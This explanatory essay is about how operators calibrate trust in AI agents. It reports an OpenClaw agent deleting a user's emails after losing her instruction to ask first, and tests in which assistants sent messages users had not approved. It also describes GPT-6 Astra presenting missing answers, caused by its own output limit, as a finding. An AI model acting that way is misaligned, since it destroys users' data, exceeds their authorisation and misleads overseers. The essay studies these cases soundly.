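# Calibrating trust in an AI agent you operate yourself

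## What it means to trust an agent the right amount

Calibrating trust in an AI agent means adjusting how much a person relies on the agent to the level it deserves. An AI agent is an AI system with tools for taking actions over many steps, such as running commands, moving files, sending messages or spending money. The operator is the person who sets the agent up, gives it tasks and bears the consequences of its actions. Engineers and psychologists studied the human side of this problem in cockpits, ships and paper mills decades before such agents existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

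Whether to trust an agent with your email has no single sensible answer, even for one agent and one mailbox, because the consequences of a mistake depend on the action. An operator might let the agent search, draft, send and delete, four permissions that may look alike on a settings page. A failed search wastes a minute, and a clumsy draft wastes the time it takes to read, but a sent message is in someone else's inbox and a deleted one may be gone for good.

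In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, began deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that Yue had run the agent for weeks in a test inbox, but in her real inbox it lost her instruction to ask before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Goldman reported that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while an entry in the OECD's incident database, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, attributes the failure to the size of the real inbox and to "compaction", which condenses an agent's long working history to fit the model's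 memory.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake". It was understandable, because weeks of good behaviour are evidence, though in this case only about how the agent handled a small inbox. Perhaps a better product would have prevented the mistake, or perhaps every operator has to build this kind of trust personally, task by task, whatever the product. Addressing that question requires distinguishing several meanings of "trust".

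### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude, a person's sense that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and a failure would hurt them. Researchers still use this definition widely. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 publications, points out that nobody needs trust where the outcome is certain or irrelevant. For example, an operator doesn't need trust to give an agent full control of a junk mail folder, because mistakes there wouldn't matter.

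An operator relies on an agent when they let it act, or accept its work, without checking everything. The agent's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs a given kind of task and stays within its authority while doing so.

Lee and See separate attitude from behaviour using a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In the mailbox, the operator might believe that the agent's last fifty drafts were fine, feel generally comfortable with its drafting, and intend to let it answer the routine mail tomorrow. An operator with 300 unread messages and a plane to catch may rely on the agent to answer everything while doubting that it will do so well. On a quiet day, the same operator may trust the agent to manage a two-line reply but write it by hand because explaining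 the task would take longer. Lee and See list workload, lack of time, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation among the factors that come between trust and reliance.

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people's stated trust in AI can be higher or lower than their reliance on it. Some people report trusting an AI system but don't use it. In one cross-cultural study, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet they shifted their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. Moral advice is quite different from email, but the study is still a warning to operators that a habit of accepting an agent's work is poor evidence that they trust it. The habit is also no evidence that they should trust the agent.

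Everett and colleagues also distinguish how trustworthy a system is from how trustworthy it looks. Developers can build a safe and reliable system, but they cannot program people's trust in it, because people infer trustworthiness from whatever cues they notice, often automatically and from very little information. This distinction does not establish how often those inferences are wrong or what an operator can do about it.

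### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information people base trust on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its record, its reliability and its ability to reach the operator's goals. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether it is being used as they intended. These roughly match the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in each other.

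Yue had good evidence about the agent's performance and purpose, but she didn't know enough about its process. The agent had given her weeks of good results before it cleared her inbox against her wishes. Its purpose was in little doubt, since the OpenClaw website, as Ahmed quotes it, opens with the words "Clears your inbox, sends emails, manages your calendar". But an operator who knew that a long history could push an instruction out of the agent's memory would have seen that a small test inbox could not show how the agent would treat a large one.

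Lee and See note that people also infer one basis for trust from another, for example when they take good results as a sign that the underlying mechanism is sound. Results in the test inbox made that inference easy. They add that trust with a single basis tends to be volatile, while trust with several can be quite stable. Stability is good only if the agent has earned the trust, because firm trust in an agent that deletes the wrong mail is worse than shaky trust.

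Performance, process and purpose all describe the system. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed 127 studies from 2002 to 2013 to find out why some users are trusting and others wary, and they identified three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's overall tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the setting and the person's state at the time. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, explain that Hoff and Bashir divide learned trust into initial learned trust, which a person brings to the first use, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during use.

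An operator might hand over the mailbox on the first day because they like new technology, because it is eleven at night, or because they have had good experiences with a similar product. None of these reasons comes from experience with this agent. Only the dynamic part of trust responds to what the agent does in this mailbox, and the other layers set its starting point.

A trusting person does not necessarily overtrust, however. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for people who scored low, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the system can do. This is too little evidence for a firm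 conclusion, but it is a reason not to judge how well calibrated someone's trust is by their temperament.

### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is the match between the operator's trust and the agent's trustworthiness. Lee and See graph trust against the system's capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal. Overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system warrants, lies above the line, and undertrust, which they call distrust, lies below it.

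In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley had already named the errors of behaviour that go with these errors of attitude. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped, and false alarms commonly cause it. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. With a mailbox agent, misuse would be letting it delete messages unsupervised when it is bad at it, and disuse would be sorting 400 newsletters by hand when the agent would have sorted them correctly.

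Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. In a workplace, managers do this to other people. Someone who runs their own agent is both manager and operator, and can easily give the agent all the interesting work and keep only the job of watching it.

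An operator can judge an agent accurately and still make a bad decision about when to rely on it. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish misjudging the options from knowingly choosing the worse one. An operator rushing to catch a plane may know it would be wiser to read the agent's replies before they go out, but let them go unread anyway. Better information about the agent would not help in that case, but reorganizing the work might.

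An operator whose trust roughly matches an agent's capability on average can also trust it badly, so Lee and See add resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows real differences in capability. When it is poor, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Specificity can be functional or temporal. With high functional specificity, a person trusts particular functions to different degrees instead of judging the system as a whole. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as circumstances change what the system can do. If an agent searches well and deletes badly, the differences that matter are mostly between tasks, so good resolution means trusting it more for one task than for another.

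Okamura and Yamada give an example of poor temporal specificity. In their online experiment, 116 people used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, they chose whether to rely on the drone's automatic inspection or check the image themselves. When the simulated weather turned bad, the reliability of the automatic inspection fell from 90% to 50%. People who received no special warning did not change their behaviour, even though the screen showed the reliability throughout. Yue had less information, since nothing on her screen showed that moving to a bigger inbox had changed the agent's reliability.

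### Right on average, wrong on both tasks

Okamura and Yamada express trust as the user's estimate of the probability that the agent will succeed, and compare it with the actual probability. Suppose an operator expects 80% success on two equally common tasks, drafting replies and choosing which messages to delete. If the agent succeeds on 98% of the drafts and 62% of the deletions, the operator's estimate is right on average but too low for drafts and too high for deletions.

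| Task | Operator expects | Agent achieves | Failures expected per 100 | Actual failures per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting replies | 80% | 98% | 20 | 2 |
| Choosing what to delete | 80% | 62% | 20 | 38 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 80% | 80% | 20 | 20 |

The operator expects the agent to succeed 80% of the time, which is the average of its success rates for drafting (98%) and deleting (62%). That trust is right overall, but it is 18 points too low for drafting and 18 points too high for deleting. A log of overall success would match the operator's estimate month after month without revealing either error.

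This error affects which work the operator checks. Out of 100 drafts and 100 deletions, 40 will be wrong. Suppose the operator has time to check 100 of the 200 and spots every error in what they check. If they trust both tasks equally, they check 50 of each and can expect to find 1 bad draft and 19 bad deletions, which is half of the failures. If they checked all the deletions instead, they would find 38. The average also depends on the mix of tasks. If deletions grew to three quarters of the work, overall success would drop to 71% without any change in the agent.

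Whether the mistake leads to misuse or disuse depends on how good the operator is at the work. Okamura and Yamada's second definition accounts for this by comparing the agent with the user. Users overtrust if they think the agent is better at the task than they are when it is really worse, and undertrust in the opposite case. An operator who would get 90% right by hand on both tasks, and knows it, will do everything themselves if they expect 80% from the agent. That is the right decision for deletions, but for drafts it is disuse, because the agent is 8 points better than they are. An operator who gets only 70% right by hand will delegate both tasks, which gains 28 points on the drafts but loses 8 on the deletions, where delegating is misuse.

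Success rates don't measure how much harm a failure does. The operator can correct a bad draft if they read it in time, but they may lose a message that the agent wrongly deletes. Their overtrust is more serious because it is in the agent's deletions, where mistakes are harder to repair.

### When the system acts

Most research on calibration concerns systems that advise. Wischnewski and colleagues found decision aids in all seven fields they surveyed, from medicine to the military. The studies of systems that take over from the human were mostly about autonomous vehicles, though one used an automated player of the video game *Pong*. None of the studies took place in real-world settings. They argue that people need less trust when a system gives advice, because they can follow or reject it and so keep their autonomy. An operator who delegates gives up that autonomy, at least until they next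 check on the agent.

When an agent acts rather than only advising, the operator must judge whether they had authorised the action as well as whether the agent got it right. For example, the agent may send an excellent email that the operator meant to hold back, or a poor one that it had permission to send.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for everyday tasks, including emailing a professor. Most rated the email as adequate or good, but all 20 named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task. The researchers call this discomfort with unauthorised action "delegation regret". One student had told the agent to send the message once it was written, but still thought a person should have reviewed it first. The wording of an instruction therefore doesn't always show what the operator has authorised, which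 makes authorisation harder to judge than the quality of an email.

In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested several assistants in a simulated world of businesses, mailboxes and people who write back, scoring them separately on reaching the goal and on doing nothing the user had not agreed to. Some tasks were traps. For example, the user might say "see what Dana thinks" about a draft they had not approved, in which case the assistant should ask before sending anything. On these tasks, three AI models with only basic instructions reached the goal in 73% to 82% of runs, but reached it without a violation in only 48% to 66%. In roughly one run in six to more than one in four, the assistant reached the goal but did something the user had not agreed to.

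Olieslagers and colleagues work for Wajo AI, which was testing its own assistant against these models, and they wrote the traps to be tempting. The rates should not be carried over to an ordinary week of email. It is the gap between the two measures that matters here. An operator who looks only at whether the job got done would count the overstepping runs as successes, and would come to trust the agent more because of them. (What the company calls a "trust rate" is the share of runs without a violation. It measures the agent's conduct, so it is a measure of trustworthiness, and nobody's attitude comes into it.)

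The worked example therefore left out how often the agent sends a draft without permission. The 98% for drafting is only the rate of good drafts, so the operator needs a separate estimate for unauthorized sending.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers would object to the way "trust" is used above. Most of them think trust is a kind of reliance but more than mere reliance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Annette Baier distinguished the two by how failure affects us. In a passage the encyclopedia quotes, she wrote that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". A person who relies on a shelf to hold is only disappointed when it falls.

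If people can trust only something capable of good will or of answering to a commitment, and software is capable of neither, then they can rely on an AI agent as they rely on a chair, but they cannot trust it. Everett and colleagues cite critics who call trust in AI "conceptual nonsense", but reply that people treat AI systems as social agents anyway. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The study shows how people think and talk, and Everett and colleagues accept that the philosophers may still be right about the concept. Donati argues that frameworks of "genuine" trust do not fit autonomous agents, but that dealings with them are morally more complex than reliance on inanimate objects.

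On the strict view, which Baier holds, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. An operator who makes the agent ask before each deletion and reads what it sends would then not trust it at all, and the more careful the operator became, the less trust there would be to calibrate. Lee and See's definition avoids this odd result. Having the agent ask before it deletes reduces what the operator leaves to it, and the operator's trust concerns whatever remains.

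Calibration matters whether people can trust an agent or only rely on it. An operator who expects 80% from an agent that manages 62% will lose mail they wanted. The sceptics do have a practical point about blame. Everett and colleagues record the worry that talk of trustworthy AI moves responsibility from developers to the systems themselves, and Ahmed quotes the researcher Kate Crawford on companies that answer for a failure by saying that "the algorithm did it". Operators can make the same excuse to themselves, but when an agent deletes the wrong messages, it suffers no consequences and the operator who misjudged it has to explain to other people why their emails went unanswered.

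## How an operator's trust forms and changes with use

Most operators adjust their trust in an agent without any method, based on what they happen to notice as they use it. Psychologists began to study this in the 1980s by putting people in charge of a simulated milk plant, and researchers have since studied it with automated cars and AI assistants. In these studies, experience changes trust, but often slowly, and what people learn on one task can affect their trust on another.

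### The milk plant

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, had people run a simulated pasteurization plant. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant in software and describes how it works. Raw milk enters a vat, and pumps move it through a heater to a valve. Milk between 70 and 85 °C goes on to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the first vat to be reheated. The operator controls the heater's steam and the pumps, and tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible. They can type in a pump rate or switch to an automatic mode that matches the rate to the flow of milk into the plant.

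In Muir and Moray's study, faults could affect how the pumps ran or what their display showed. People rated their trust after each session, so the researchers could compare these ratings with how people used the pumps. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. People used the automation they trusted and worked by hand when they distrusted it.

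It can be reasonable to lose trust over a harmless fault, because the fault is still evidence about the machine. If a mailbox agent gets a client's name wrong in a draft and the operator corrects it before sending, the mistake does almost no harm, but the operator has learned something about how the agent handles names.

People also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found the same pattern in a similar plant. This is a sensible way to divide attention, but it makes mistaken trust hard to correct. An operator who trusts the agent too much with deletions stops checking what it deletes and so misses its mistakes. An operator who distrusts the agent and sorts the mail by hand gets no new evidence of how well the agent would have sorted it.

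John Lee, who later wrote the review of trust in automation with See, ran four experiments for this dissertation. In the first, operators' trust took time to change after a fault, and the effects lasted several trials whether the fault was brief or continuous. In a related experiment that John Lee and Moray published in 1992, as summarized by Jieun Lee, trust was lowest when the fault first appeared. It then rose even if the fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level. Perhaps operators learned to work around a fault once they could predict it. If so, their trust in the plant as a whole rose again because they had become better at running it, even though the automation had not improved.

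Whether people handed over control depended on more than their trust in the automation. In John Lee's second experiment, a model combining trust, confidence in one's own manual control and individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in people's use of three automatic controllers. A third experiment replicated the result with different faults. This work led to the view that people are more likely to rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, as described in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026).

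Operators can misjudge their own accuracy as well as the agent's. An operator who would wrongly delete 30 messages in 100, but expects to wrongly delete only 10, will do the job themselves rather than give it to an agent that would wrongly delete 20. That is the wrong choice, even if their trust in the agent is accurate.

*The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) compared automation with human partners in simulated process control. Trust was related to how people allocated tasks in both cases, but less strongly with a human partner.

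Muir had expected trust in a machine to develop as some psychologists thought it did between people. It would rest first on predictability (the machine acts consistently), then on dependability (the machine as a whole is capable), and finally on faith that the machine will cope with situations nobody has seen yet. Muir and Moray found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of trust at the start. When Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students, dependability was generally the best predictor throughout, and the type of fault had a fairly small effect on trust. Twelve people are too few to settle the order, but faith and dependability both concern the machine in general, and neither result suggests that new operators start by carefully tallying what it does.

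### After a visible error

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students view slides of terrain and decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid that the students trusted at first. After seeing the aid make mistakes, the students distrusted even reliable versions of it, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. Biswas and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people give visible failures more weight than successes.

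Students who knew why the aid might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve that trust. Knowing the cause did not make them more accurate. Explaining why an aid might make mistakes can therefore correct undertrust if the aid is good, but it can also create overtrust if the aid is bad.

*Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025) describes phases in which trust forms, breaks down, recovers or stays stable. A trust violation is any behaviour by an AI agent that reduces a person's trust in it, and trust repair is the attempt to restore that trust. Because these definitions depend on the person's reaction, an agent that deletes the wrong message has not committed a violation if nobody notices the mistake. Sending an unauthorized email may be a violation even if the email is well written.

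Repairing trust can also conflict with calibrating it, and Kox stresses that the aim of collaboration is not to maximize trust. If an agent is bad at choosing what to delete, an operator is right to stop trusting it with deletions, and restoring that trust would make the operator's trust miscalibrated again.

An AI agent can apologize after every mistake without any change to how it works, so an apology alone is no evidence that it will do better next time. Between people, an apology may show that someone has understood the damage and will take more care. An agent's apology could have similar value if it comes with a change, such as a new rule that the agent loads at the start of every session. The operator should then check whether the rule works, because a well-worded apology could accompany a useless rule.

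An explanation of a failure is more useful to the operator if it shows when the failure is likely to happen again. For example, if Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails because the large inbox pushed her instruction out of its memory, an operator should trust it less on long jobs but has little reason to distrust it with a two-line reply. This explanation improves the resolution of the operator's trust as well as its level. "I misunderstood your request" would not, since it could apply to any mistake on any task. The agent's explanation may also be wrong, and the operator has better grounds for believing it if they can reproduce the failure on test messages.

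Later good performance has the most direct experimental support as a way to restore trust. Jieun Lee found that trust lost through a fault could recover as people kept using an error-free machine, and cites driving studies in which it recovered fully. In one of these, Kraus and colleagues (2019) found that drivers' trust in a self-driving car dipped just after it asked them to take over, but otherwise kept growing. In the milk plant, trust recovered only partly. The kind of failure may explain the difference, because a takeover request at least alerts the driver that the car needs help. Jieun Lee lists other influences on recovery, including how large and variable the fault is, where and when it occurs, and how much people know about it.

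Successful runs are evidence that a repair worked, but only if the old failure could have happened during them. If a fault appears only when the agent works through thousands of messages, the operator can learn almost nothing about it from a month of short tasks.

### One assistant, several tasks

In the milk plant, distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate component or to other systems. With an AI agent, distrust could spread from one job to another or stay with the first, because jobs such as drafting and deleting are separate but the same assistant does both.

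Biswas and colleagues tested whether people judge an AI separately on each such task. They recruited 240 adults in the United States to work with a simulated AI assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The researchers wrote the assistant's answers in advance so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each person did ten rounds of each task, in an order that varied between people. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

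To judge how well people learned, the researchers compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical account of how evidence should change a belief. Their version treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a number of imagined earlier observations, *n*. If the person currently puts the AI's chance of success at *m*, the next result should change that estimate by

(*f* − *m*) / (*n* + *t*)

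where *f* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *t* is the number of answers seen so far, including this one. A large *n* means a firmly held belief that moves little. To estimate *n* for each person, the researchers asked in advance what they would believe if the next answer turned out to be right, and what they would believe if it turned out to be wrong.

Suppose an operator expects 80% success from a mailbox agent and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine results. One failure should lower the estimate by 8 points, to 72%, while one success should raise it by only 2 points, to 82%. The operator already expected success, so they learn less from it than from a failure. Some loss of trust after a visible error is therefore reasonable, and a sharp drop is an overreaction only if it is larger than the evidence warrants.

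In the experiment, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required (52% in the main analysis, and 47% to 49% when the data were handled in other ways). If the operator in the example adjusted half as far, their estimate would drop to 76% after a failure. If the agent then succeeded at its true rate of 62% for deletions, the operator's estimate would still be about 73% after 20 results, including that first failure, compared with about 65% under the rule.

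The figure of one half is somewhat uncertain because the researchers calculated the correct step from people's own answers to hypothetical questions. Not everyone answers such questions carefully, and random errors would make people look slower to learn than they are. The figure is also an average over successes and failures. People could react too little overall and still give failures too much weight, so the result does not contradict Dzindolet and colleagues.

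Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next in the main analysis, or 4 points higher in a simpler one. The AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task had no separate effect once the researchers accounted for people's impressions of it. If the same rates held for an agent managing a mailbox, an operator who had learned that it drafts with 98% accuracy would initially rate its deletions 11 to 16 points higher than an operator who had learned that it drafts with 62% accuracy.

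The researchers regard any carryover as irrational because the three tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict. Participants knew they were using one assistant, and good performance on one task can be a fair sign of good performance on another, especially for someone who knows nothing else about the assistant. An operator with no experience of the agent's deletions has to base their initial trust on something else. The carryover does harm when the operator treats that initial trust as if it were based on a record of deletions.

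The impression carried over from the previous task probably had little effect on delegation in this experiment. As in the milk plant, people were more likely to delegate when they rated the AI highly and less likely when they were confident in themselves. A rating 10 points higher went with about 21% higher odds of delegating, and self-confidence 10 points higher went with about 14% lower odds. Given how much of an impression carried over and how ratings were related to delegation, a 10-point better impression from the previous task would raise the odds of delegating at the start of the next one by only 6% to 9%. People could then begin to correct the mistake, since they got feedback after every round.

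Operators whose agent manages a mailbox rarely get such feedback. They may never find out that the agent deleted an invitation, so a belief carried over from the drafting task could last much longer than it did in the laboratory. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested single decisions with immediate feedback, and that longer conversations with an AI would be harder to analyse.

People who trusted automation more in general also gave higher first estimates, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point trust scale. Those who scored higher on a test of AI literacy expected more from the assistant at the start, too.

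### What experienced users of Claude Code do

Laboratory studies last hours at most, whereas operators may use an agent for months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines longer-term use through records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users could approve each action or let Claude Code run without asking, which Anthropic calls full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

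Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Anthropic interprets the increase as a shift from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. On this view, people can rely on the agent more and still pay attention.

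The rise in interruptions is evidence against the idea that experienced users stop supervising the agent, but several other factors could produce the same two curves.

Settings are the most obvious explanation. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the increase in auto-approval may only reflect people finding the option they had wanted all along. Switching to auto-approval would also increase interruptions, because someone who approves each action can refuse it beforehand and has less need to stop the agent midway. If experience did nothing except move people from approving to auto-approving, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns when approving each action and 21% when auto-approving for the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%. This rough calculation assumes that all sessions have the same number of turns. A gap that large is possible but seems unlikely, so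 something about the users or their work has probably changed as well.

Auto-approval may rise with experience partly because the users who stay differ from those who leave. Anthropic's data on experience cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published the results on 18 February 2026, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. Such heavy users may have been unusually willing to delegate from the start. Suppose that, of 1,000 new users, 200 always auto-approve and 800 never do. If 500 of the 800 tire of the prompts and quit, the share who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their mind. Following the same people over time would show how much of the increase comes from this selection, but Anthropic's curves group users by experience.

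Experienced users may also take on harder work. Anthropic found that people interrupt more often when the goal is more complex, and acknowledges that this could explain part of the increase. A user could interrupt more without being more watchful, because there is more to correct.

The reasons for interrupting are mixed as well. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 14% came from users who had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Much of this is supervision, but some is ordinary tool use. An interruption rate also counts only the times people stepped in, so someone who interrupts 9% of turns could be catching every serious mistake or missing most of them.

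Users could also be right to rely more on an agent as it improves. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic argues that better models cannot be the only cause of growing autonomy, because the longest turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, without jumping when new models came out. It suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. It also concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, which would mean that many users trust them too little. That may be true of coding, though the company has an interest in people using its agent more.

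Some people may also rely on the agent more without trusting it more. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, constant requests for approval lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A tired user might turn the requests off, just as a rushed operator might let emails go out unread.

Active monitoring plausibly describes some experienced users, but the figures don't establish that their trust is well calibrated. The pattern also may not carry over to other work. Anthropic notes that software work is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare software before releasing it. The operator of a mailbox agent, by contrast, has to interrupt it before it sends the message.

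In a conversation on Simon Willison's weblog in July 2026, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, remembered having to read permission prompts when first trying the tool, around the release of Opus 4. Thariq now found those days hard to recall, saying, "I don't even remember pressing yes and allow." This is only an anecdote from someone who works on the product, but it gives a sense of how the change can feel.

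Auto mode lets Claude Code work with fewer requests for approval. Anthropic made it the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Someone who signs up now can therefore give the agent that freedom without choosing to, and before seeing any of its work.

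## What choosing a product settles and what it leaves to the operator

If Anthropic picked that default well, a new user of Claude Code may rely on the agent about as much as they should without having tested anything. That would count against the claim that operators must build trust themselves rather than get it with the product.

Trust is an attitude, so in a trivial sense nobody can sell it. But people do buy things that they then trust about the right amount. Most drivers have never tried their brakes in an emergency, yet they are right to expect them to work, because manufacturers and regulators test brakes and every driver needs them to do nearly the same job. The case for thinking that AI agents are different has three premises:

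1. To calibrate trust in an agent, an operator needs evidence of how it performs on their own tasks.
2. Only the operator can say what they have authorised and what a mistake would cost them.
3. The agent, the tasks and the operator's wishes all change, so old evidence and old instructions stop applying.

If all three are true, calibrated trust depends on facts the seller does not have at the time of sale, so an operator cannot get it by buying a product.

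### Benchmark scores and an operator's own work

The best evidence for the first premise comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tried to hand its own work to AI models. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) described the set-up. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the context a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without help. Epoch graded the results against the criteria it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

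Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number. In October, the index had put OpenAI's model three points ahead of the other leader, although the two did equally well on the work. So a buyer who went by the index in November would have had no reason to prefer either model, though the choice mattered a good deal for Epoch's work.

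The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The October round gave each model one attempt at each of 11 tasks, so a model that lost half its marks on four tasks through bad luck would drop 18 points. Benchmarks are also better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ranking the leaders. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, generally trail on benchmarks, and at Epoch they struggled even with well-defined tasks.

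An operator can't learn from either kind of score how much checking the work will need. Hong and colleagues point out that an output meeting 65% of the criteria is still a failed task, because Epoch would reject it or send it back, and a person has to find the faults first. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. An operator who didn't know about the limit could easily have believed that finding.

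A single score can also hide differences between fields. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke down an earlier set of index scores and found GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on the benchmark's 206 professional tasks but calls it bad at software engineering. In both cases, someone choosing a coding agent would do better to ignore the overall ranking.

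Some benchmarks are poor. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch had recently examined eight, of which it verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. A published score may also come from a setting that customers cannot use. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI raised an older model's result on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5% around the launch of GPT-6 Astra, then said it might reverse the change because the higher figure came from such a setting.

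Operators don't always have to run their own tests, even though all this suggests that general scores are a weak guide to particular work. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tried Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved all but one task at least once. If each task had three runs, the unsolved task accounts for three of the five failures, and the model succeeded in 58 of 60 runs on the rest. A Rails programmer can use that result and has no good reason to repeat the tests. Epoch's results are much less useful to the operator of a mailbox agent, because Epoch did not test judgement about what to delete.

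The first premise is therefore too strong. An operator needs evidence about tasks close to their own, and strangers sometimes have it, but it is hard to know which tasks count as close. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) finds that the newest models still do much worse than people at parts of many tasks, but that these gaps are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe. If so, it is also harder to predict from someone else's results where an agent will fail.

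### System cards and safety tests

Developers publish a system card with a major model to describe the dangers they tested for and the safeguards they added. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has sections on biological threats, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement and attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. A buyer can learn from the card which problems the developer looked for and which it admits to finding. Most of these are dangers to society at large, and a buyer can learn little from the card about how often the agent will delete an email its operator wanted to keep.

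An operator who chooses an agent gets a model together with its tools, memory and permissions, and those other parts can fail even when the model is sound. Leon Staufer, who led a survey of 30 agents, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers report on the model but disclose little or nothing about the agent built on it. Summer Yue's accident may be an example. If compaction caused it, the fault was in how OpenClaw managed its memory, and even an excellent system card for the underlying model might not have covered it.

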